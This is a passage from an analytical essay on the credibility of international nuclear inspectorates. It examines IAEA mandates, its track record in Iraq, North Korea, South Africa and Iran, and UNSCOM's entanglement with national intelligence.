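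While the protocol was in use, inspectors visited several undeclared sites in Iran and made important discoveries. But Vertic attributes the most startling revelations of 2003 and 2004 to Iran's admissions that it had deceived the IAEA. The protocol's broader legal powers helped, but inspectors still depended heavily on Iran's cooperation.

### Questions that measurement cannot settle

By 2015, the IAEA had spent a decade confirming with little difficulty that all of Iran's declared material was accounted for. Other governments most wanted to know whether Iran had tried to design a bomb. Design work can involve calculations, conventional explosives and ordinary industrial equipment, with no nuclear material to weigh. Even an accurate measurement of enriched uranium doesn't show whether a government means to use it in a reactor or a weapon.

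In February 2006 the Board asked Iran for access to individuals, purchasing records, equipment with both civilian and military uses, and certain military workshops. It acknowledged that these requests went beyond Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. Iran replied that it had no legal obligation to answer allegations about weapons work. A former Western diplomat quoted by Vertic thought the IAEA could still ask such questions and expect answers, and called the subject "a grey area". Both positions are understandable. A limited mandate reassures a state partly because the state can refuse questions outside it, but such a refusal doesn't show whether the state is hiding something.

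### Technical findings and political judgements

The Iranian case also tested the division of work between the inspectors and the Board. In principle, inspectors establish the facts and the Board decides what those facts mean. This protects the inspectors, who can report a discrepancy without accusing a government of anything.

The legal texts are less clear than the principle. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report "any non-compliance", and the Board acts on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". Iran argued that only inspectors could determine non-compliance, and pointed out that their reports had never used the word. The IAEA and other governments disagreed. There was also a dispute about what had to follow a finding. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, while under INFCIRC/153 it "may" do so when the IAEA can't verify that there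 has been no diversion.

The Board knew of extensive violations in 2003 but did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and it did so without consensus. Iran then cited the delay as a reason to doubt the finding. Vertic suggests that an earlier decision might have strengthened the IAEA's credibility, but might also have ended the cooperation that gave the agency most of its information.

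The Director General could not stay out of politics either. Mohamed ElBaradei, who held the post until 2009, resisted pressure to give the Board a formal report on the evidence of weapons work because he feared it would escalate the crisis. US officials had told him that the IAEA was "not in the business of diplomacy". His successor, Yukiya Amano, gave the Board a summary of the evidence in 2011. Both decisions were bound to affect diplomacy, even if the measurements behind them were sound.

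### The price of an acceptable mandate

The mandate that is easiest for states to accept also detects least. The main versions compare as follows:

| Mandate | What inspectors could examine | What it left out | How states responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of 1965–68 | Particular facilities and materials | The rest of the state's nuclear activities | Many accepted them to obtain nuclear supplies |
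| INFCIRC/153 | All nuclear material in peaceful use, but in practice mostly what the state declared | In practice, secret sites | The NPT requires it of members without nuclear weapons |
| Additional Protocol | The wider nuclear industry, with more access and sampling | Any duty to declare weapons design work | Voluntary; Iran applied it for about two years |
| The Board's requests to Iran in 2006 | People, purchasing records and some military workshops | Unrestricted access | Iran denied any legal obligation |

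A cheating state has much more to lose from a broader mandate than a compliant one, which gives up only some secrets and accepts some inconvenience. The cheating state will therefore fight hardest against the powers that would be most useful for catching it.

Other governments can sometimes gain broader access by offering concessions. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted closer monitoring of its enrichment work for periods of 10 to 25 years, and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, in return for relief from sanctions. It still refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and Western negotiators later said they had lacked the leverage to get more. Russia insisted on a clause stating that these measures would not set a precedent for any other state.

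## Track record: how the IAEA's findings raised and lowered its credit

A state can't tell from an inspectorate's mandate whether the inspectors it lets in will report honestly. Their past findings may give some idea, but most findings are weak evidence because a dishonest inspector would have reported the same thing. If inspectors confirm that all of a power station's fuel is there, as every government expected, nobody learns much about the inspectors.

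A finding is better evidence of the inspectors' honesty if someone can later check it, or if it contradicts the governments that fund them, lend them staff or give them information. A government hostile to the IAEA usually suspects it of serving the United States, so findings that contradict US claims should matter most to that government.

### How much one finding should count

Suppose a state thinks it equally likely that an inspector is honest or captured. An honest inspector contradicts its sponsors half the time, and a captured one does so 5% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the probability of honesty after one contrary finding:

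(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.275 ≈ 91%

If the inspector agrees with its sponsors instead, the probability falls:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 34%

A finding that contradicts the inspector's sponsors therefore raises the state's trust much more than one that agrees with them lowers it. If the inspector contradicted its sponsors once and then agreed with them in the next three cases, the state would still put the chance that it is honest at 59%.

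These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. A captured inspector might contradict its sponsors on small matters to look independent. If it did so 25% of the time, a contrary finding would raise the probability of honesty only to 67%. When the evidence is so clear that any inspector would report the same thing, agreeing with a sponsor leaves the probability at about 50%.

A contrary finding could also mean that the state under inspection has captured the inspector, who would then clear it whether or not it was guilty. Later checks help show whether this has happened. If an honest inspector's all-clears prove right 90% of the time and a captured inspector's only 50%, a confirmed all-clear raises the probability that the inspector is honest from 50% to 64%.

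### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Missing Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War harmed the IAEA's reputation more than any earlier failure. While inspectors checked Iraq's three declared facilities, a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing refined uranium ore. The United States knew this and the IAEA did not, according to Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who twice served as a director of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq (Kelley 2023, in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*).

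After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They soon found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material and many hidden facilities. Kelley thinks the IAEA's team would almost certainly not have discovered the uranium enrichment plants without satellite imagery and American experts. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, adds that one Iraqi official had worked as an IAEA inspector and used what he had learned to help outwit later inspectors.

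The IAEA's failure to find the programme suggested that a clean report from the agency meant less than governments had assumed. It was much weaker evidence of dishonesty, since an honest inspectorate that looked only at declared material would also have missed the programme. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* said the discoveries raised questions about the IAEA's competence.

The inspectors did better in the 1990s, though they also made mistakes. Some environmental samples were contaminated at the IAEA itself, and the false results led to wrong accusations against Iraq. The IAEA then tightened its procedures and built a clean laboratory with money from a member state. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the IAEA removed or secured all of Iraq's known uranium compounds and dismantled all the known enrichment plants. Hymans (2014), reviewing a history of these inspections,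 concludes that inspections and sanctions together reduced Iraq's nuclear programme to nothing. Few people outside the inspectorate could be sure of that at the time.

### A mismatch in North Korea's plutonium

According to Walsh (2011), the failure in Iraq pushed the IAEA to take a tougher approach to North Korea. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late. In May it declared its nuclear material, including less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had extracted all the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

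Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and the waste left over from extracting it. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should match, but these didn't. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992. The plutonium also didn't fit North Korea's account of how it had used the fuel in the reactor. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, explains that the analyses pointed to several extraction operations, and so to more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

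The samples couldn't show how much more plutonium there was. The IAEA would say only that the missing amount might be "grams or kilograms". Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, drew on intelligence as well as the inspections and thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, roughly enough for one bomb.

Inspecting two undeclared buildings might have settled the question. American satellite images suggested that they were waste stores, which North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. North Korea called them military sites and objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded access. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT, and accused IAEA officials of abandoning their impartiality and joining a hostile country's "plot".

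The finding agreed with what Washington suspected, so on the first set of numbers above, a suspicious government would have lowered its estimate of the IAEA's honesty. But the agreement is very weak evidence about honesty either way, because North Korea had presented the plutonium and waste itself, and any honest laboratory would have reported the mismatch. The case did reflect well on the IAEA's skill. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, finds that of four prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA detected violations only in this one.

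Nobody has fully checked the result. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily and haphazardly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct its history. A decade after North Korea's original declaration, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* still described the agency as unable to verify that declaration.

### South Africa's dismantled weapons

South Africa presented the opposite problem, because its government wanted inspectors to confirm its account. In 1993 it announced that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and it invited the IAEA to visit. Kelley counts seven devices, all dismantled by 1991. The government had also destroyed most of the records.

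IAEA staff spent hundreds of person-days reconciling South Africa's figures for enriching and disposing of uranium. Kelley, the IAEA's only weapons engineer, checked the claims about the weapons, which took only about 30 person-days. South Africa agreed to every visit the IAEA asked for, but ruled out questions about its foreign suppliers and about the military systems for delivering the weapons. As far as the inspectors could determine, everything it had declared about its weapons work was true. They finished verifying its initial declaration of nuclear material by 1995, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

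This was good evidence that the IAEA could handle a difficult accounting job when the state cooperated, but weak evidence of its honesty, because no powerful sponsor seems to have wanted a different answer. It is also hard to check now. The IAEA kept the inspection reports in Vienna. In the late 1990s it lost the files on day-to-day operations, and it shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008. Kelley's account fills part of the gap, but he is partly assessing his own work. The Iraq files are better preserved, and the five permanent members of the Security Council routinely received copies of those findings.

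### The aluminium tubes and the Niger papers

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. Charbonneau (2023), who covered the inspections as a journalist, recalls that senior UN officials were at first inclined to believe the American allegations, and that some were sure they would find proof. Soon after New Year, ElBaradei told him that the inspectors had found "no smoking gun". If Charbonneau's memory is right, the evidence changed the inspectors' minds.

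ElBaradei reported to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, after 218 inspections at 141 sites. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the text of his report, deals at length with Iraq's attempts to buy 81 mm aluminium tubes. The United States believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets.

The inspectors went through design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes, and interviewed the people involved. They wanted to know why Iraq had specified the tubes so precisely and kept changing the specification. The original tolerances were set before 1987, based on measurements of a few imported rockets that Iraqi engineers wanted to copy. The copies worked badly, and several committees then changed the design. A team of centrifuge specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was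 very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Kelley adds that the specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket.

ElBaradei also spoke about papers that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The IAEA compared their format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the papers were not authentic. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from a US government laboratory, Jacques Baute of the IAEA recalls that this was obvious once he could spend a couple of hours with them. He was troubled that they had first passed through many hands in national governments. Four days after ElBaradei spoke, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted his conclusion and noted that the United States had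 voiced doubts when it handed the papers over.

In the last weeks of inspections, inspectors searched the records of Iraqi trading companies in a way that either side could check afterwards. A French-led team made two exact copies of each hard drive, gave one to Iraq under an IAEA seal, and computed a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit of the data.

ElBaradei cautiously concluded that the inspectors had so far found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and he wanted them to continue. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

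The American-run Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and, by Kelley's account, confirmed virtually all of the IAEA's findings that Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2002–03. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* quotes the group's head, David Kay, telling the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong".

The IAEA's finding on Iraq is the strongest evidence of honesty in its record. It contradicted the United States on a question of war, and the United States later confirmed it despite having strong reason to prove it wrong. However, France and Russia opposed the invasion and presumably welcomed the finding, so the case shows only that the IAEA could resist Washington, not that it could resist every powerful member.

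### Who changed their minds

The US government gave the IAEA little credit before the war. Democracy Now! (2003) reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about the tubes to the Security Council on 7 March, after ElBaradei had rejected it. A former inspector interviewed in Uttryck Magazine's *Twenty years since the invasion in Iraq* (2023) remembers a strong bias against the UN in much of Washington.

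Kelley also suggests a more mundane reason, which is that people had forgotten the inspectors' track record. In 1995 he tried to interest US agencies in documenting Iraq's old nuclear programme, but they thought the subject was dead. The analysts who took up Iraq in 2002 started almost from scratch and often reused intelligence from the 1980s, some of which inspectors had dealt with a decade earlier.

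According to Hymans, Washington and London accepted only after 2003 that the inspections had worked. The IAEA and ElBaradei won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005.

States hostile to the IAEA show little sign of having given it credit for 2003. Iraq quoted the inspectors in its reply to Powell, which ReliefWeb published, but an accused government will quote helpful evidence from anyone. *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020) is a more useful test. Maslov and Ustinov, Russian diplomats in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, call the IAEA's work honest and professional, and attribute trust in it to impartiality, qualified staff and decades of proven methods. They never mention the tubes or the Niger papers, even though their main worry is that intelligence services will feed the IAEA false information. Iran has made the same complaint.

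Exposing the forgery may have made that worry worse. A colleague who was with Baute when he examined the papers says in the PNNL interview that states again became suspicious of the IAEA's use of intelligence. They seem to have given more weight to someone passing the inspectors false papers than to the inspectors detecting the forgery.

The political scientist Robert Brown is more positive about the effect on the IAEA's standing. In *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (2012), he argues that the agency grew from a pawn of the superpowers into an authority whose rules states follow, and he lists Iraq in 2002–03 and Libya in 2004 as cases that reinforced this. But he explains the change mainly by governments' continuing demand for the IAEA's services, and states can obey an authority without trusting it. Libya gave up its nuclear programme after watching the invasion of Iraq, so its decision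 is weak evidence that it trusted inspectors.

### Few cases, new leaders and the choice of where to look

Only the last of these four episodes involved a finding that both contradicted a major sponsor and later passed an independent check. A government that updates its view from a single case relies heavily on guesses, such as the 5% in the worked example. Kelley also warns that conditions in South Africa, Iraq and Libya differed so much that success there doesn't guarantee success in the next country.

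The IAEA's record was also built partly by people who have since left. All the inspectors who went to South Africa have retired or died, and the agency has had two directors general since ElBaradei. Suppose a state was 91% sure that the IAEA was honest, but now thinks there is a 30% chance that a change of leadership has made the old record irrelevant. Without that record, the state would be only 50% sure. Its confidence therefore falls to 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 79%, before the new leaders have done anything.

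Finally, an accurate inspectorate may still examine some states much harder than others. Maslov and Ustinov fear something close to this when they describe someone setting the "watchdog" on "inconvenient" countries. A test would compare how the IAEA handled similar doubts about a friendly state and a hostile one. The closest pair is perhaps Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, both of which the IAEA's Board reported for non-compliance. But Romania had admitted its violations and asked the IAEA to investigate, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

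## Inspectors who depended on national intelligence

Inspectors who suspect a hidden weapons site have to decide where to look, and the best information often comes from the intelligence services of governments hostile to the state being inspected. Inspectors tend to look in the wrong places without that help, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991. But using it makes them look like spies to the state they are inspecting, and occasionally some of them are spying.

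Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies and international inspectors have complementary strengths. Agencies are better at finding the early signs of secret work, while inspectors can go to the site and confirm or disprove an allegation because governments see them as legitimate. Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit sharing intelligence with inspectors, but that doing so is controversial and creates risks for both sides.

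Suppose a state has 1,000 buildings that could hide a weapons laboratory, and inspectors can visit 50 of them in a year. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of visiting the right one. With a foreign government's list of ten likely buildings, they might have a 60% chance after only ten visits. But the inspected state sees only that the inspectors went straight to ten particular buildings, and it can't tell whether someone chose them to find a laboratory or to see inside its barracks.

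### What governments lend and what they may get back

Governments lend inspectors information, photographs, people and equipment, and all of these can bring something back to the lender.

| What a government lends | How the inspectorate can check it | What the lender may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A tip about a site | Visit the site | Whether its source was right |
| Photographs from aircraft or satellites | Compare them with what inspectors see on the ground | What the objects in the photographs really are |
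| Experts | Have colleagues from other countries repeat the work | Whatever the experts saw and remember |
| Equipment | Have independent engineers take it apart | Whatever the equipment secretly collects |

A tip is the easiest of these to check if it names a place. Equipment may be the hardest, because a device can do its official job and also do something else.

An intelligence agency that gives inspectors information learns something in return, even if every inspector is discreet. If it supplies ten addresses from one defector and the inspectors report that all ten were empty, the agency learns about the defector's reliability and about the contents of ten buildings it could not enter.

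### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and equipment

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq was supposed to declare what it had so that inspectors could check the declaration, but it hid much of it.

UNSCOM had few resources of its own, so it relied on governments to lend it experts, many of whom stayed on their home countries' payrolls. The United States also flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for it. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, described one example in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999). A U-2 photographed about 100 military trucks that had fled into the desert as inspectors approached a suspected weapons store, but Iraqi officials said there had been no trucks.

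According to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), a review for the Security Council, the inspectors accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. They also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 filled and unfilled chemical munitions, and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full existence Iraq had concealed until 1995. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so its review was not fully independent.

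Depending on national intelligence caused trouble from the start. Butler's predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, recalled that American team leaders on a 1991 inspection had reported their findings directly to Washington. He says he objected strongly and stopped it.

### The disclosures of 1999

On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's special security services. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the reports, this information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

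UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, and it had a genuine inspection purpose. Inspectors listened to the radio traffic Iraq used to direct the hiding of weapons, and the people who hid the weapons also belonged to Saddam's inner circle. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quotes American officials who acknowledged receiving information from the inspectors but called it a by-product of UNSCOM's mission.

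A more damaging report followed on 2 March, when Gellman (1999) wrote in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had run another operation and deliberately kept it from Ekeus and Butler. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites by remote camera, and from 1996, with Iraq's consent, a new system sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Some of the technicians the United States lent to build and maintain the system were intelligence operatives. They hid equipment in it that intercepted ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

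American officials told Gellman they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. They also didn't want their access to Iraqi communications to depend on an international body that might stop operating.

The evidence is stronger for the operation that UNSCOM knew about, which the US government confirmed. For the hidden one, Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it, though in January a senior official had flatly denied placing American agents on UN teams. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd.

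At least one other government seems to have suspected something much earlier. Gellman's sources said an Iranian agent in Baghdad had told Tehran that the Americans were probably intercepting communications from the UN's headquarters there. Britain picked up the message and asked Washington about it in May 1997.

### The replies of Butler and Ritter

Butler at first denied the accusation completely. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes him: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" According to Riley (1999), he conceded within days that someone might have secretly passed information from his team to the United States, though he denied any part in it. After the March report, he reportedly said in private that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

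According to Butler's account to Scoblic, Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned from UNSCOM in 1998, claimed that Butler had sold out UNSCOM to the CIA and that an American agency had used the inspectors' access to listen to Saddam's private communications. Butler replied that he had reduced the use of national intelligence in 1998 because he feared for UNSCOM's reputation, and had refused some proposals outright. He also said that Ritter had invented meetings and claimed to have been present at events he had missed.

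Gellman's account supports part of what each man said. It suggests that the United States did exploit UNSCOM, as Ritter claimed, but without telling Butler. If so, the United States had taken control of some of the inspectorate's equipment but did not control the people in charge.

Butler also told Scoblic that members of his staff from other countries had leaked reports and assessments to their own governments. He thought Russia was hypocritical to complain about American spying, because he had no doubt that the governments that complained had fully debriefed their own officials. If he was right, Iraq had reason to worry about several governments rather than one.

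The UN could do little to establish the facts. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999) says that the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, did not oversee UNSCOM's operations, because UNSCOM answered to the Security Council. His staff also had no access to American secrets. When Annan first heard the allegations, he asked Butler about them, and Butler denied them.

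### How UNSCOM lost access

The inspectors left Iraq before the disclosures, so the disclosures did not cause their departure. Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's disarmament work in August 1998. In December Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing inspections, and he withdrew his staff for their safety before American and British bombing began on 16 December. FAIR, a group that monitors the American press, has criticised newspapers for misreporting the departure.

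But the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and American newspapers were now reporting much the same. In January, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cited officials and diplomats who said the inspection system was unlikely to survive. Russia demanded Butler's immediate resignation. He left at the end of June, and in December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM.

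Spying was probably only one of several causes of UNSCOM's end. The Security Council was already divided over sanctions, and Butler mainly blamed the loss of the Council's support. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, records that Ekeus blamed the British government for forcing UNSCOM's dissolution despite American doubts.

### UNMOVIC and one-way traffic

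Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Amorim's panel had advised using UN employees wherever possible in place of experts on loan, and using inspections only to carry out the Security Council's resolutions. The new monitoring system was to be "if anything, more intrusive" than the old one.

The successor was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, took charge of it in March 2000. Its inspectors were UN staff on UN salaries. Blix also made it a rule that governments could tell inspectors where to look but could expect nothing in return, which he described in the IAEA Bulletin (2004) as "only one-way traffic". He thought Saddam had good reason to fear that inspectors would tell foreign intelligence agencies where his conventional weapons were, making those weapons easy targets.

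The rule had critics. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, agreed that inspectors should never carry out missions for an intelligence agency, but it thought that refusing to share information with governments would make inspections less effective. For example, when inspectors found a machine that could have both civilian and military uses, they routinely asked the supplier's government about it, and to do that they had to describe the machine.

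Blix's rule could not stop all information from getting back to the United States and Britain, because UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council, where both had permanent seats. They could therefore see whether their tips had led to any findings. The rule mainly prevented them from getting more information than the other members did.

Inspections resumed in November 2002. When Blix reported to the Security Council in January 2003, UNMOVIC had a staff of 260, including about 100 inspectors, and had carried out about 300 inspections. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he said that Iraq had given access to every site the inspectors asked to see, promptly in all but one case.

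The new rules may have made it easier for Iraq to give way, but Iraq was also facing the threat of invasion. Blix thought Iraq became much more cooperative once about 50,000 American troops had gathered nearby. There is no good way to separate the effect of the rules from that of the troops.

The tips turned out to be poor. Blix said that UNMOVIC carried out about 700 inspections and found no weapons of mass destruction. It found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested: a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket engines and several empty chemical warheads. Each failed tip was evidence that the agencies' sources were unreliable. In Blix's view, the American and British governments failed to think critically about those sources, many of whom were defectors who wanted regime change. The inspectors' results, like the IAEA's findings on the aluminium tubes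 and the Niger papers, had little influence on the decision to invade.

### Why governments hold back what they know

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) explains that a government often wants to reveal that another state is breaking the rules, but doing so may expose how it found out. If it publishes a photograph or an intercepted message, the cheating state may work out which agent or device to look for. An international organisation can help by receiving the information in confidence, analysing it and acting on it without circulating it widely.

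They tested the idea with new data on the intelligence that governments disclosed to the IAEA and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. When the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The finding about sharing fits the theory well. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because it could mean that better information deterred states from building secret sites or that states hid them better. The IAEA also gained wider legal powers and better techniques after 1991, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of protecting secrets.

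Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that the arrangement gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. A government with many satellites can give the IAEA information about its enemies but not its friends, which would bias where inspectors look even if every tip were true.

### Russia's objection

Russia has made a similar complaint for years about the whole-country assessments it objected to in 2012, which the IAEA calls the state-level concept. Tariq Rauf, a former head of the IAEA's office for verification and security policy, explains how they work in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*. Analysts list the steps the state would have to take to make a bomb, note which technologies it lacks, and watch for signs that it is acquiring them. If a country has reactors but no plant for extracting plutonium, for example, they would look for purchases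 of the necessary equipment. Such purchases may never appear in the state's declarations, so outside information matters more than it did when inspectors mainly checked declared material.

Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a 2014 speech by Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative on the IAEA's Board. Berdennikov accepted that the IAEA could use information from third parties, but objected that its staff alone decided what to believe. He thought false allegations were common and could help start wars. He wanted the IAEA to disclose the origin of any information it had not collected itself and defend that information before the Board, where the accused state could reply.

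Like Russia, the former IAEA officials Rauf and Kelley criticised the lack of any transparent process for receiving intelligence and confirming that it was authentic. Governments usually handed material to a senior official or gave a private briefing at an embassy. Rauf and Kelley preferred the procedure of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, where the accusing state presents its evidence to a council and the accused state can answer. They also warned that the IAEA must not become a way for intelligence agencies to check the accuracy of their own information.

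Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, applied this to the documents behind the allegation that Iran had worked on a weapon. According to an account he cites, German intelligence got them from a member of an exiled Iranian opposition group. The IAEA never showed Iran the complete set. Jenkins says nobody has proved the documents false, but he finds doubts about them reasonable.

The IAEA says in its defence that it tests what governments give it. In its 2011 report on Iran, it judged the information credible overall because material from many governments was consistent with the agency's own findings and with some of what Iran had said. It also showed, by exposing the Niger papers, that it could reject a forgery, at least when it had genuine letters for comparison. Rauf thinks that the IAEA can't independently verify intelligence itself, and can use it only as a reason to ask questions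 and look for other evidence.

His position seems the most defensible. Full disclosure of the kind Russia wanted would protect an accused state, but Carnegie and Carson's evidence suggests it would also discourage governments from sharing intelligence. If inspectors use tips only to decide where to look, and any accusation must rest on what they find there, the accused state can at least challenge the finding, though it still has no say in which tips the IAEA receives.

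### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in, striking nuclear sites.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks. In September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on access to the bombed sites, including the risk of contamination, but inspectors never got in. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and started a longer war. Hürriyet Daily News reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities.

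By then the IAEA had lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency estimated that this would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information about the stockpile.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Security Council action unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it. Both countries had joined Iran in a statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

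The two sides were no closer to agreement by mid-November. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the bombed sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, proposed gradual technical steps that could begin without a peace deal. Iran wanted a wider political settlement first. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

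### Do inspections help choose targets?

Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of helping their enemies. Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, calling the agency a link in a chain from technical reporting to political justification and then to war. In November, the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that the IAEA's request to visit the damaged sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

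The evidence for Baqaei's charge is mainly the order of events. The IAEA issued a critical report on 31 May 2025, the Board acted on it on 12 June, and the bombs fell on 13 June. Rauf says another IAEA report came out around the time of the 2026 attack. He understands why people see a connection, but thinks it is wrong to treat the reports as the basis for military action.

RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a British defence institute, gives some support to Rauf's view. Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. The IAEA had also reported no credible indication of a continuing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme in Iran, which was awkward for anyone who wanted to justify a war. However, the commentary concedes that the Board's decisions are political, and that the United States and its European allies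 proposed the resolution of June 2025.

Gharibabadi offered no evidence that the IAEA intended to help the American military, and he qualified his claim with "probably", but he has a point about the likely effect of an inspection. Inspectors would go to the damaged sites to find out whether the uranium and equipment had survived. If they reported that most of the uranium was intact in a particular tunnel, the United States would learn both that its bombs had failed and where to aim next. The IAEA's confidentiality rules might not prevent this, because the agency reports to a Board that includes the United States. The fear is also more reasonable because newspapers reported that information from UNSCOM's inspections had helped the United States choose targets in Iraq.

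One site at Isfahan complicates the charge that inspectors help attackers find their targets. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli attack prevented it. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that the attackers bombed. If they are right, the attackers did so without any help from an inspection of the plant. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

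Grossi replied that inspectors provide the best and most credible information about Iran's programme, and that going without it is bad for everyone, beginning with Iran. He pointed out that Iran says its programme is peaceful but won't let the IAEA confirm it. When journalists asked him about an American reward of $20 million for information on the programme, he declined to comment on a political matter. His argument answers the accusation of bad faith well, but it answers the worry about what an honest report would reveal less well.

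Iran has asked for a special procedure for inspecting sites in wartime. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) quotes the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, as saying that the damaged sites could not be inspected without one. Such a procedure might delay reports or leave out exact locations, but the Board would then have to accept less information about the missing uranium. It would not stop another attack. After the 2025 strikes, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, asked what guarantee Iran would have against further strikes if it cooperated, and the IAEA has no authority to give one.

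## Reciprocity: the Standing Consultative Commission and mutual inspection

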